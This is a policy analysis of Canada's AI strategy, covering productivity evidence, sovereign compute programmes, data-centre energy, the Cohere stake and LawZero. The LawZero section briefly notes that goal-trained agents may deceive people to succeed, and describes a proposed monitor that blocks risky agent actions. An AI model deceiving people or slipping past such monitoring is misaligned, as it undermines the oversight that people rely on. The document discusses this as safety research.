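All these measures assume that using AI makes organizations more productive, but the evidence is strongest for particular tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

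Gains on single tasks do not always improve a worker's overall results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on their earnings or hours.

Results for whole companies are mixed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity over the previous three years, though they expected gains in the next three. By contrast, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Pal and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 12,000 European and American companies and estimated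 that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, after trying to account for the possibility that successful companies are more likely to adopt it.

These studies mostly cover earlier and weaker AI systems, so they may understate what companies can gain now. Still, the European estimate allows a rough check of Canada's growth target. If adoption rose from 12 to 60 percent of businesses, and the new users were of average size and each gained 4 percent, total output would rise by about 2 percent. Reaching the 3 percent the government hopes for would require larger gains per company, which more capable AI might bring, or deeper use by companies that already have it.

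Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the gains went mainly to medium-sized and large companies, and were greater where companies invested in software, data and training as well. Most of the businesses that Canada needs to reach its 60 percent target are small. Among businesses using AI in early 2026, only 24 percent of those with one to four employees had trained their staff in it, compared with 68 percent of those with 100 or more. Canada could therefore meet its adoption target but gain less than the government expects. Statistics Canada plans to start publishing data in 2027 on the benefits of AI for businesses.

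## Building computing power under Canadian control

Wider use of AI requires more computing power, and foreign companies own and control most of the AI data centres and cloud services in Canada. The government considers this foreign control a risk because a foreign state could restrict those services or claim authority over the data on them. It therefore wants more sovereign compute, but it has not always used the term in the same sense across its programmes.

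### What makes compute sovereign

According to the strategy, sovereign infrastructure must operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law". Whether a data centre meets that standard depends on where it is, who owns it, who runs it, which governments can give its owner orders, and who made its chips and software. The table compares two federal programmes on these points. The rules for the planned public supercomputer come from ISED's *Program guide*. The rules for which suppliers counted as Canadian under the AI Compute Access Fund come from ISED's *Program Guide* (2025).

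| Question | Public supercomputer | Compute Access Fund, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In Canada | In Canada |
| Ownership | Canadian entities must own the core equipment or control it by contract | Any company incorporated in Canada, including a foreign company's subsidiary |
| Operation | Canadian institutions decide who uses the system and for what | No rule on Canadian control |
| Governing law | Safeguards must limit a foreign party's power to restrict access | No rule on foreign legal powers |
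| Origin of chips and software | Foreign parts allowed | No rule |

Under the 2025 rules, an American cloud company's Canadian subsidiary counted as domestic if it kept its equipment and its customers' data in Canada. The supercomputer's operator has to pass a stricter test, which requires enough expertise, and enough access to its suppliers' private code, to review changes to the system's software before accepting them.

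### Canadian health records on an American cloud

Suppose a hospital in Halifax keeps its patient records with the Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud company, in a data centre in Montréal. Canadian privacy law applies to the records, but an American prosecutor who suspected one of the patients of a crime could ask an American judge for a warrant. Under the CLOUD Act, the company would then have to hand over any records in its "possession, custody, or control", without a Canadian court's approval. Those would normally include records held by the subsidiary that the parent company could retrieve.

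The prosecutor would have to show probable cause to believe that the records contained evidence of a crime. The company could object that handing them over would break Canadian law. The judge might then weigh the two countries' interests, but the outcome would be uncertain. The hospital might never get the chance to object, because an American court can forbid the company to tell it about the demand. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person.

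If the hospital encrypts the records and holds the only keys, the company has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model usually has to process the records in readable form on the company's machines.

A Canadian-owned supplier would be safer. An American prosecutor would usually have to go through Canadian authorities to get the records, although a Canadian company with enough business in the United States could still fall under American jurisdiction. Ownership also matters if Washington orders companies to stop serving a foreign customer, since it can give that order directly to an American company. For most hospitals, a demand for one patient's file is a small risk. A cut-off of service is probably even less likely, but it would affect every patient at once.

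### The "build-partner-buy" rule

To reduce this dependence, the government adopted a rule it calls "build-partner-buy". Canada will build its most important capabilities at home whenever possible, and will work with trusted allies or buy existing products when that is "appropriate", though the strategy gives no test for deciding when it is. As one such partnership, Canada agreed in October to join a European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*), and it also plans to share infrastructure with Germany.

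The main domestic measures predate AI for All. Trudeau's government announced them in Budget 2024, with $2 billion over five years. OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) lists them as public supercomputing, the Compute Access Fund and support for private data centres.

### The public supercomputer

The government promised to build a "world-leading" supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and SMEs. On 15 April, ISED had already opened a competition to build the system (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). The winner can receive up to about $890 million over seven years to design, build and run it. That maximum is about 22 times the $40 million the 2021 strategy set aside for AI researchers' computers.

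Only Canadian non-profits, universities and colleges can lead an application, though companies can join as partners. The winner may lease equipment if it shows that the lease meets the sovereignty rules. A separate organization will train and support users and connect the machine to the national system researchers already use to get computing time.

Applications closed on 1 June. ISED wants the machine to offer significant service about 18 months after the winner signs a contract, so a contract in early 2027 would mean opening in the second half of 2028. Canada could still meet the 2031 deadline even if the project were delayed by a year and three-quarters, as the previous programme was. But ISED does not appear to have named a winner by early December, and it warns in its guide that the funding depends on Parliament's approval.

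The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW), because power limits how many chips they can run. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign large scale AI data centres* (2026) cites the investment company Brookfield's estimate that a large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build, plus more than $30 million per megawatt for the computing equipment. If those are US dollars, the cost in Canadian dollars is higher. At $40 million per megawatt, $890 million would pay for about 22 MW, and less after the winner covers running costs.

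El Capitan, one of the fastest American government supercomputers, draws about 30 MW. Canada's machine could therefore rank among the larger public research systems, but not match the data centres where companies train the most advanced models, which can draw hundreds of megawatts.

### The Compute Access Fund

To get help paying for cloud compute, a company must be incorporated in Canada, have fewer than 500 employees, and either earn revenue or have completed a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capital funds. It must also be developing an AI product or service, with a plan to sell it and a compute contract in place.

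The fund covers projects with compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million. BetaKit reported that, under terms Solomon announced on 26 November, it pays up to 80 percent of eligible costs if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50 percent otherwise. The earlier rate for Canadian providers was 67 percent. The largest award is therefore now $4 million with a Canadian-owned provider and $2.5 million with any other. The ownership requirement also appears to close a gap that had let American subsidiaries count as domestic.

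Under the 2025 guide, companies could use the money to train a model, adapt an existing one or run a product for customers, but not for technical support plans or data transfer costs. They had to pay their bills first and claim the money back, which is hard for a start-up with little cash. Some also had to repay the contribution, depending on how much ISED expected the project to benefit Canada.

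The new rates strongly favour Canadian providers. Suppose a company can rent the compute it needs from an American provider for $400,000. The fund would pay half, leaving the company to pay $200,000. The company would pay the same amount to a Canadian-owned provider that charged $1 million, because the fund would pay the other $800,000. A Canadian provider can therefore charge up to two and a half times as much without costing its customer more. This should bring business to Canadian providers, as Solomon intends, but they will have little reason to cut their prices unless they compete with one another or ISED checks what they charge.

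The fund has spent its money slowly. The first call for proposals closed in July 2025, and ISED aimed to make decisions within 60 to 90 business days, but it did not announce the first 44 awards until May 2026. Solomon added 45 more in November, which brought the total committed to about $118 million for 89 companies, or $1.3 million each on average. The fund had then committed less than 40 percent of its original $300 million, even though demand had far exceeded the budget. The extra $700 million will help companies only if ISED also approves projects faster.

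The current call is for health and life sciences companies, which have until 4 January 2027 to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

### Partnerships for commercial data centres

The government is relying mostly on private investors to build new capacity, which the Compute Access Fund does not do. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, it invited Canadian companies to propose data centres with a planned capacity of more than 100 MW that would serve a wide range of Canadian clients. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists the criteria, which include sovereignty, energy use, cost and readiness, with a preference for projects that involve Indigenous partners and Canadian suppliers. Hemmadi and Osman reported that ISED received 160 proposals.

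The successful companies sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding instead of receiving a grant, and then negotiate what help they need. The government hopes that promising to buy computing power for its own use will make private investors more willing to finance the rest.

By early December, Ottawa appears to have publicly named only one project, which belongs to the telecommunications company Telus. Solomon announced in May that the government and Telus were advancing a project in British Columbia, but Ottawa had not yet committed any funding (Government of Canada, 2026). Hemmadi and Osman described the project as three new facilities with a combined capacity of 150 MW. Telus said that its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. In June the government wrote that it was finalizing its partnerships, but it did not list the companies.

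Bell, a rival of Telus, has a much larger plan, to expand a 300 MW project in Saskatchewan to 1,200 MW for about $50 billion. The memorandum behind the expansion is also non-binding and is with the province, not Ottawa, according to Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*. Friesen (2026) pointed out in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* that the expansion still needs customers, electricity and approvals.

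### How much of the need this would meet

The strategy cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,500 MW, of AI compute by 2030.

| Capacity | GW | Share of the 2030 need |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres available in Canada in 2026, by Boston Consulting Group's estimate | 0.3 | 5% |
| Access for Canadian AI companies promised in Budget 2026 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Proposed federal partnerships by 2030 | 0.85 | 15% |
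| The same partnerships at full size, with no date | 2.3 | 42% |

Adding the rows could count some capacity twice, because the 500 MW in the budget may come partly from the same data centres as the 850 MW. The last figure also looks better than it is, because the partnerships may not reach full size until well after 2030, and by then the country will probably need more than 5.5 GW.

Even if every partnership succeeds, about 85 percent of the compute in 2030 would have to come from elsewhere. The government expects large American cloud companies to supply much of it and says they are still welcome where they bring "clear benefits". It aims to provide a Canadian alternative for those who need one. The strategy does not estimate how much of the country's computing is too sensitive for a foreign provider, such as work for hospitals, the armed forces and tax authorities, so it is unclear whether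 the partnerships' 15 percent would be enough.

At $40 million per megawatt, 850 MW would cost at least $34 billion and 2.3 GW at least $92 billion. Bell's plan comes to about $42 million per megawatt, which suggests the estimate is realistic. The government also expects investment in the "tens of billions", nearly all of which would have to be private.

### From Budget 2025 to Budget 2026

Budget 2025 provided $925.6 million over five years for "sovereign public AI infrastructure", but $800 million of it came from money set aside in the previous budget, according to Lewis (2025) in *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*. About $126 million was new. The supercomputer will presumably take most of the total.

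In the same budget, the government told Solomon to negotiate with data centre developers but gave him no new capital to offer them, The Logic reported. It did say the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal investor in public works, would be able to invest in AI projects. Carney's government also chose not to revive a $15 billion financing scheme that Trudeau's government had announced in December 2024 but never launched.

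In Budget 2026, the government promised to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW through "backstops and offtake agreements". An offtake agreement is a long-term contract to buy what a project produces, and a backstop is a promise to pay if another buyer cannot. Ottawa has used similar tools for mines and carbon capture.

Data-centre developers need large commitments from customers before anyone will lend them the money to build. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped to design the $2 billion compute strategy, called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers prefer big foreign companies with good credit to young Canadian ones that may not survive. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (*Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, 2026).

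The details were still being worked out in November, but the government seemed likely to group small companies together and guarantee their purchases. For example, ten start-ups might each want 2 MW in a new data centre. Building and equipping that 20 MW would cost at least $800 million, and a bank might doubt that all ten would stay in business and keep paying. With an offtake agreement, the government could sign for the 20 MW itself and pass the capacity on to the start-ups. With a backstop, the start-ups would sign, and the government would pay only for those that failed. If two failed and nobody took their place, it would owe the rent on 4 MW.

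A backstop costs little while demand for AI is strong, because another customer will quickly take over the space. In a slump, many start-ups could fail at once with nobody to replace them, and taxpayers could end up paying for outdated chips. The government could limit this risk by keeping guarantees short or using the spare capacity itself.

Mullin thought 500 MW was a reasonable target. He said it would be a lot of compute today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

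Osborne objected that the budget does not define "sovereign AI compute" and that Canada has a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of projects with that label. The government already has a usable definition in its rules for the supercomputer. If it does not apply those rules to the 500 MW, a backstop could support an American-owned data centre.

### Imported chips and foreign partners

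Some of the Canadian projects depend heavily on American technology. A "sovereign" project by Bell, Cohere, Hypertec and Buzz HPC will run on a platform from the American chip company Nvidia, on hardware that Hypertec builds in Canada, according to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*. In September Bell also signed a memorandum with the American company Cisco to provide sovereign AI infrastructure that uses Cisco's networking and security technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Bell signs agreement with Cisco to collaborate on sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026).

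The government acknowledges that the graphics processors used for AI come almost entirely from abroad. It plans to strengthen chip design and production in Canada, partly by spinning off a federal research centre that makes photonic chips, which use light to carry data. But photonic chips do not replace graphics processors, and the strategy includes no commitment to a factory for the most advanced chips.

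The best reply to this objection is that buying a foreign machine creates less dependence than renting a foreign service. A provider can cut off a rented service overnight, while a company that owns its chips can keep using them if relations with the supplier's country break down. Canada might then have a few years before it needed replacements. Software is a weaker point, because equipment soon becomes risky to use without security updates. The supercomputer's operator will at least be able to inspect the updates it installs. ISED's call for large data centres mentions only "sovereignty factors", so whether the data centres' operators can do the same will depend on their contracts.

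Saskatchewan gives more weight to ownership. Its new framework for data centres describes "preferred partners" as Canadian-owned companies headquartered in Canada, according to Blakes' *Shaping data centre development*.

### Electricity

Data centres use power day and night. A 100 MW data centre running at full capacity uses as much electricity as roughly 80,000 Canadian homes. The full 5.5 GW of data centres would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, around 8 percent of the electricity Canada now generates.

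The government describes the electricity grid as one of Canada's main advantages, since more than 83 percent of its power comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, but admits that little power is available for large AI projects today. Budget 2026 proposed $52 billion more for electrification, mostly in tax credits, to double capacity by 2050 (Reevely, 2026, *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*). But the need for compute is expected to reach 5.5 GW by 2030.

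The national average also hides large differences between provinces. Quebec runs mainly on hydroelectricity, while Alberta relies mostly on natural gas. The advocacy group Environmental Defence warned in its *Statement from Stephen Legault* that 30 proposed data centres in Alberta could double the province's demand for electricity and add at least 24 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Developers will probably not build all 30, but locating a data centre in Canada does not guarantee low emissions.

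If a utility has to build new lines and power plants for data centres, it may pass the cost on to its other customers. Ontario plans to require large data centres to get approval before they connect to the grid, and to give priority to those that pay the full cost of expanding it (Government of Ontario, 2026). McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches data centre playbook* noted that the province had not yet set a minimum size for the rule, though it had earlier suggested 50 MW.

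### Water and local opposition

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their equipment, and they keep backup generators that pollute the air when they run. Canada's cold climate reduces the need for cooling, as the government points out. Closed systems that reuse water also save water, but they often need more electricity. A project's water use depends on its design and location, and a town with a small river has more reason to worry than one on the Great Lakes.

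Two-thirds of Canadians told Angus Reid they would oppose a data centre where they live, and calls for a moratorium have grown. Supporters of data centres reply that strict limits would send investment and skilled jobs elsewhere, according to National Post's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres* (2026). ISED told the newspaper that planning and zoning are up to municipalities.

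On 3 September Solomon and the president of the Federation of Canadian Municipalities announced five principles for data centres. Projects should bring lasting local benefits, avoid shifting electricity costs to Canadians, minimize water use and environmental harm, be open about their local effects, and have strategic value for the country. HCAMag's *Ottawa announces Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* reports that 23 companies signed, including Telus, Bell, Cohere, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

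The principles have no legal force, and a critic quoted in CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026) expected no consequences for companies that broke them. In the University of Ottawa's *Canada announces new framework around data centre projects*, a researcher who maps data centres across the country called the announcement "absolutely necessary" but asked how the government would measure costs and local effects. *Responsible Data Centre Development Principles Leaves Questions About Farmland Protection* (Farms.com, 2026) noted that none of the five principles deals specifically with the loss of farmland.

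Others were more positive. Google, in *Supporting Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026), promised to "pay our own way" and help bring new energy online. The Pembina Institute, an energy think tank, supported the federal framework's direction but said its success depended on the provinces (*Federal data centre framework sets right direction*, 2026).

Ottawa could enforce the principles on some projects without a new law. It can make limits on water use and emissions a condition of a federal guarantee or purchase contract, and withhold payment if the developer exceeds them. The provinces would have to set the rules for companies that build without federal help, including the American cloud companies that Ottawa expects to supply much of the country's compute.

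## Keeping companies, intellectual property and profits in Canada

Canadian data centres would do less for the economy if the companies that use them moved abroad. The government admits in AI for All that too many promising companies grow elsewhere, often because their customers and investors are in the United States. In June it planned grants, investments, purchases and tax changes to keep more of them at home. In October it agreed to buy part of Cohere, going much further than the strategy had suggested.

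### How the value leaves

Suppose a federal grant pays for a professor's work on a new way to train AI models. A foreign company can hire the students who know the method best, or sponsor the next stage of the research in return for rights to the results. It can also wait until a start-up has shown that the method sells, then buy the start-up. Canada still gains salaries, taxes and experienced founders, some of whom start new companies in Canada. But the foreign company gets the patents and later profits, and it decides where to hire next.

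The strategy has no figure for how many Canadian AI patents belong to foreign companies. In a widely quoted estimate, Canadian patent lawyer Jim Hinton found that foreign companies owned about three-quarters of the patents linked to researchers at the Vector Institute and Mila, and Canadian companies about 7 percent. Some of these researchers also worked for foreign companies, and employers normally own what their staff invent. Raquel Urtasun, for example, co-founded Vector and ran Uber's self-driving research lab in Toronto. The estimate therefore does not prove that three-quarters of publicly funded inventions left the country, but it does suggest that Canadian companies got few of the patents from the researchers the 2017 strategy was supposed to keep in Canada.

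The federal department ISED wrote that nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country, but named no source. The number closely matches a 2025 analysis by Leaders Fund, a Toronto venture capital firm. Leaders Fund looked at start-ups that Canadians launched in 2024 and that had raised more than US$1 million, and found that only about a third had their headquarters in Canada. If this is the source, ISED applied a finding about one year's best-funded start-ups to all Canadian-led start-ups. The words "end up" can also mislead by suggesting that the companies left Canada, when a Canadian living in California may have founded one there.

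Canada ranked fifth in the world for venture capital in AI in 2025, with $3.1 billion, according to ISED. But much of that money went to a small number of deals, and the government worries that other companies will look for investors abroad and then move there.

### Public investment in growing companies

The main new instrument is the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will offer "flexible growth capital" to promising AI companies and "at times" buy shares in them. *Canada's AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* (Scott, 2026) reports that Ottawa previously favoured grants, loans and contributions to venture capital funds. With a grant, the public gets no direct share of the profit if the company succeeds. The government cited France, Japan and the United States as countries that already take stakes in their technology companies.

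Solomon said in the summer that the government might lead some investment rounds. "There's often a lack of a lead investor, we could play that role," he said (Cole, 2026, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*). A lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and smaller investors usually follow. As the lead, Ottawa could ask for a board seat or a right to approve any move of the company's headquarters. Solomon mentioned both debt and equity but said the structure was still under discussion. The government does not appear to have published the fund's rules by early December.

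Those rules matter more than the size of the fund. A government that owns 10 percent of a company through ordinary shares, with no special rights, cannot stop the other owners from selling it. A public investment can still help indirectly, because a company that can raise its next $50 million in Toronto has less reason to seek it in San Francisco. However, the fund could make only ten investments of that size.

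The government may also use its new $25 billion sovereign wealth fund, the Canada Strong Fund, "where appropriate". The fund is 50 times the size of the growth fund and could hold shares for decades. By contrast, venture capital funds usually have to return money to investors after about ten years, which is one reason they push start-ups to sell. But if the wealth fund has to earn a good return, its managers may also be tempted by a high foreign offer.

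A third source, the $1.75 billion for venture capital from Budget 2025, has moved slowly. Joly announced on 22 October 2026 that fund managers could apply for $700 million of it. EconoTimes' *Canada Opens C$700 Million Fund-of-Funds Call Under C$1.75 Billion Plan* (2026) described this as the plan's first open application process. This part is a fund of funds, which invests in venture capital funds that then choose the companies. Officials were still designing a separate $675 million part for later-stage companies.

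That $675 million is 90 percent of a $750 million allocation. Investors had argued for months over how to use the allocation. *Canadian VC industry hails federal funding boost* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the money but still saw a gap in early-stage funding. Later-stage funding comes when a company is most likely to leave, but it cannot help a start-up that has already moved to the United States to raise its first million dollars.

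### Helping researchers found companies and protect inventions

The strategy provides $130 million for commercialization at Amii, Mila and Vector, including "Founders-in-Residence" programmes for new AI entrepreneurs. Researchers who get practical help at an institute may be more likely to start a company nearby, and the institutes can introduce them to local customers. The government has not announced any condition that would keep these companies in Canada afterwards.

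Private money is also going into this early stage. In January 2026 Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched the Venture Scientist Fund, which plans to invest US$100 million in more than 55 companies from Canadian research universities. That averages at most about US$1.8 million per company, enough to start one but not to keep it independent once it needs to raise hundreds of millions.

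The government will also spend $159 million from Budget 2025 on two programmes, Elevate IP and IP Assist, that help smaller companies manage their intellectual property. Many founders do not know which inventions to patent and which to keep secret. If they publish an invention before applying for a patent, they can lose the right to patent it in many countries.

However, a company that gets public help to file patents can sell them abroad, or a foreign buyer can acquire the company along with its patents. The programmes therefore make Canadian inventions more valuable without making them more likely to stay in Canada. The government could change that by requiring companies to offer the patents to Canadian buyers first or to repay the subsidy if they sell them abroad, but the strategy includes neither condition.

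### The government as a customer

As an anchor customer, the government would give young companies revenue and a reference to show other buyers. Foreign customers may well doubt a product that the company's own government does not use. The strategy would use the federal Buy Canadian policy to make the government an anchor customer, but it sets no spending target.

When a government buys from a company instead of investing in it, the public gets a service even if the company later moves. A long contract that requires staff and data in Canada would also give a foreign acquirer a reason to keep part of the company there.

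In February 2024 Ottawa gutted its last programme for buying from innovative companies because departments had repeatedly spent less than they were supposed to, Hemmadi and Osman reported. More recently it has made small purchases from Cohere and Ada Support, mostly for pilot projects and tests. Officials have good reasons to be careful, since a failed project with a start-up can end up before a parliamentary committee, while nobody blames them for choosing a large, established supplier.

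Digital Transformation Canada may help with the paperwork, but it does not remove the reason for officials' caution. Publishing each year how much each department buys from young Canadian companies would at least show early on whether the old problem had returned.

### The Canada Growth Incentive

The Canada Growth Incentive, the new tax break in Budget 2026, has two main parts, according to McIntyre.

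- **An exemption for entrepreneurs** would cover up to $15 million of the gain from selling a business.
- **A longer deferral for investors** would let shareholders postpone tax for up to five years in some circumstances if they reinvest in Canadian small businesses. They now have until the end of the following calendar year.

The exemption resembles an American programme for Qualified Small Business Stock, which exempts gains on eligible shares from federal tax after a minimum holding period. Claudio Rojas, who heads the National Angel Capital Organization, argued that investors put money where after-tax returns justify the risk.

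Canada taxes half of a capital gain, at a top federal rate of 33 percent, so an entrepreneur with a $15 million gain would save almost $2.5 million in federal tax, or somewhat less after existing exemptions. The government expects the whole incentive to cost $715 million over five years, enough for fewer than 300 savings of that size.

The deferral directly rewards people for reinvesting in Canadian companies. The exemption makes founding a company in Canada more attractive, but founders benefit when they sell, possibly to a foreign buyer. It could bring more start-ups to Canada but do little to keep the successful ones independent.

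### One start-up and a foreign buyer

Suppose a start-up in Waterloo has developed AI software that designs better batteries. The federal government provides the $20 million it needs. Three years later, an American company offers $400 million for the whole company. The table compares a grant with two kinds of public stake, assuming $20 million buys 10 percent of the start-up and no later investors reduce that share.

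| | Grant | Ordinary 10 percent stake | 10 percent stake with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa's direct return from the sale | Nothing | $40 million | $40 million, if it allows the sale |
| Who gets the patents | The American buyer | The American buyer | The buyer, but only on terms Ottawa accepts |
| Who decides about the Waterloo office | The American buyer | The American buyer | The buyer, within those terms |
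| If the company fails instead | Ottawa loses $20 million | Ottawa probably loses most of it | Ottawa probably loses most of it |

The ordinary stake doubles the public's money, which Ottawa could invest in the next company, but it does not keep the battery software in Canada. Ottawa needs the veto for that, and could use it to demand, for example, that the research team stay in Waterloo for ten years.

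However, a veto means Ottawa might block the best offer other investors receive, so they will pay less for their shares or ask the founder to refuse the public money. The strongest start-ups have the most choice of investors and are the most likely to refuse. Strict terms could therefore leave the government with the weaker companies.

Ottawa also has some power over foreign takeovers without owning shares. Under the Investment Canada Act, it can review a takeover of any size and block it if it would harm national security. But it reviews only larger deals for their economic benefits. The threshold for private American buyers is roughly $2 billion, so a sale of the battery company would fall far below it.

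The Canada Growth Incentive would hardly affect the founder's choice of buyer in this case. If she owned 30 percent, she would receive $120 million, and the incentive would save her only $2.5 million in tax.

### Cohere

Cohere is the government's most important test of this policy. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the University of Toronto, founded the company, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* (2026). Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments. Its main selling point is that customers can run the models in secure settings and keep control of their data. The models are less capable than the best American ones, but a bank or a defence ministry may value control more than capability.

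Cohere's revenue reached US$240 million in 2025, and investors valued the company at US$7 billion that September, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). On 16 September 2026, Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds smaller language models for businesses and public agencies. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already backed Aleph Alpha, planned to provide €500 million.

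The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Aleph Alpha's base in Heidelberg becomes a research centre. Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both countries and to adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. In late October the company was still completing the deal.

Cohere, the Canadian company, is the buyer in this merger, so the deal differs from the usual case of a start-up lost to a foreign owner. It gives Cohere German customers and expertise that might have taken years to gain. But Cohere will now have obligations to both Canada and Germany, and if it can afford only one new research team, both countries may expect to host it.

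### The public stake in Cohere

On 29 October Carney announced that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, alongside Schwarz, Bell and Nvidia. Joly had said a year earlier that Canada would make Cohere a national champion. The investment is probably the federal government's largest ever equity investment in a single private technology company, according to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026). It is more than three times the size of the entire Tech Growth Fund, so that fund alone cannot have paid for it.

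*Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the investment is part of a financing round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) cites an earlier report that the deal would value the company at US$20 billion, or roughly $28 billion. At that value, the full $1.6 billion would buy less than 6 percent of the company. The government's votes alone could not stop a sale, so it will depend on the terms of its agreement to prevent one.

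The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return.

| Cohere's promise | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new, well-paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | Easy, if Cohere reports its Canadian staff every year |
| At least $1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 | Fairly easy, though the list does not require Canadian-owned suppliers |
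| Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters | Easy on paper, harder if the most important decisions move to Berlin |
| Research partnerships, and opportunities for students and recent graduates | Hard, because there is no number |
| Continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Hard, because the work is not specified |

The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress. This gives it influence until it makes the last payment. After that, it will need another way to enforce the promises, such as a right to sell its shares back to the company. Investors were still asking which milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government would have.

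The list also omits intellectual property. Cohere could keep its headquarters in Toronto, hire 1,000 people and still transfer patents or its best models to a foreign subsidiary. The full agreement may forbid this, but the government did not announce such a condition. The government has taken a looser view of what makes a company Canadian than in the Compute Access Fund, where the highest subsidy is only for Canadian-owned providers.

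The government said it was investing on a commercial basis, so the financial risk is relevant. The US$20 billion valuation is nearly three times Cohere's value a year earlier and more than 80 times its 2025 revenue, although the company has grown since and will add Aleph Alpha's business. If the valuation fell to US$7 billion, the public's $1.6 billion investment would be worth about $560 million. If Cohere became a leading supplier to governments outside the United States and China, taxpayers could make a large profit.

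Besides holding shares in Cohere, Ottawa pays the company for a model that public servants use, and its safety institute works with Cohere on the safety of the company's systems. When a department chooses between Cohere and a smaller Canadian rival, the choice may now affect the value of the government's shares. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by putting the shares under independent managers and publishing the reasons for large contracts.

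Soltys (2026) reports in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* that Solomon presented the stake as part of a wider effort to keep AI champions in Canada. Solomon has said that the stake will not be the last. Nichols (2026) reports in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* that Champagne called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and expects the state to play a larger role in creating champions.

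### LawZero

LawZero is a non-profit, so it has no shares for a foreign company to buy. Yoshua Bengio founded it in Montréal in 2025 and chose this structure to protect its research from commercial and political pressure. It aims to build AI that is safe by design and can oversee the AI agents that companies release.

Bengio calls his approach Scientist AI. Most companies train agents to achieve goals, which can lead an agent to deceive people if deception helps it succeed. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Before another agent acted, it could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would be blocked if the risk was too high. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and nobody has shown that such a system could reliably judge agents more capable than itself.

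The government promised to support research on Canadian foundation models "built with safety at their core", but it gave no amount and reserved no money for LawZero. It also said such work could lead the world if "scaled commercially", which is hard to reconcile with LawZero's choice to stay out of the market.

A non-profit keeps only part of its value in the country, because foreign companies can hire its researchers and use whatever it publishes. That may be good in this case, since a method for controlling dangerous AI would protect Canadians more if American and Chinese developers used it too. Non-profit status is not permanent protection either. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a business to raise the money it needed.

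### Picking winners

Many of the objections to government stakes in companies come from the technology industry that the government wants to help. Lucy Hargreaves, who heads Build Canada, said the strategy would make the government a venture capitalist "instead of unleashing private capital". Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators feared "strange and counterproductive incentives" and did not think a possible public stake would persuade companies to grow in Canada. He wanted better conditions for innovative companies in every industry. The worry is that founders will spend time lobbying ministers that they should spend winning customers, and that a government will keep funding a failing company it has backed to avoid embarrassment.

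Arvind Gupta, the Task Force member, thought the growth fund could work if Ottawa invested alongside experienced venture capital firms and let them choose the companies, as Israel had done in the 1990s. The Israeli government put money into new venture funds with private partners, who could buy out its share on good terms. Canada's new fund of funds is close to this model, but the Cohere investment is not, because ministers had named the company as a champion long before they bought shares.

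The government can reasonably answer that private investors joined the Cohere deal and accepted the same risk. However, two of those investors, Nvidia and Bell, could profit from Cohere's growth even if the shares did badly, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and Bell works with Cohere on data centres.

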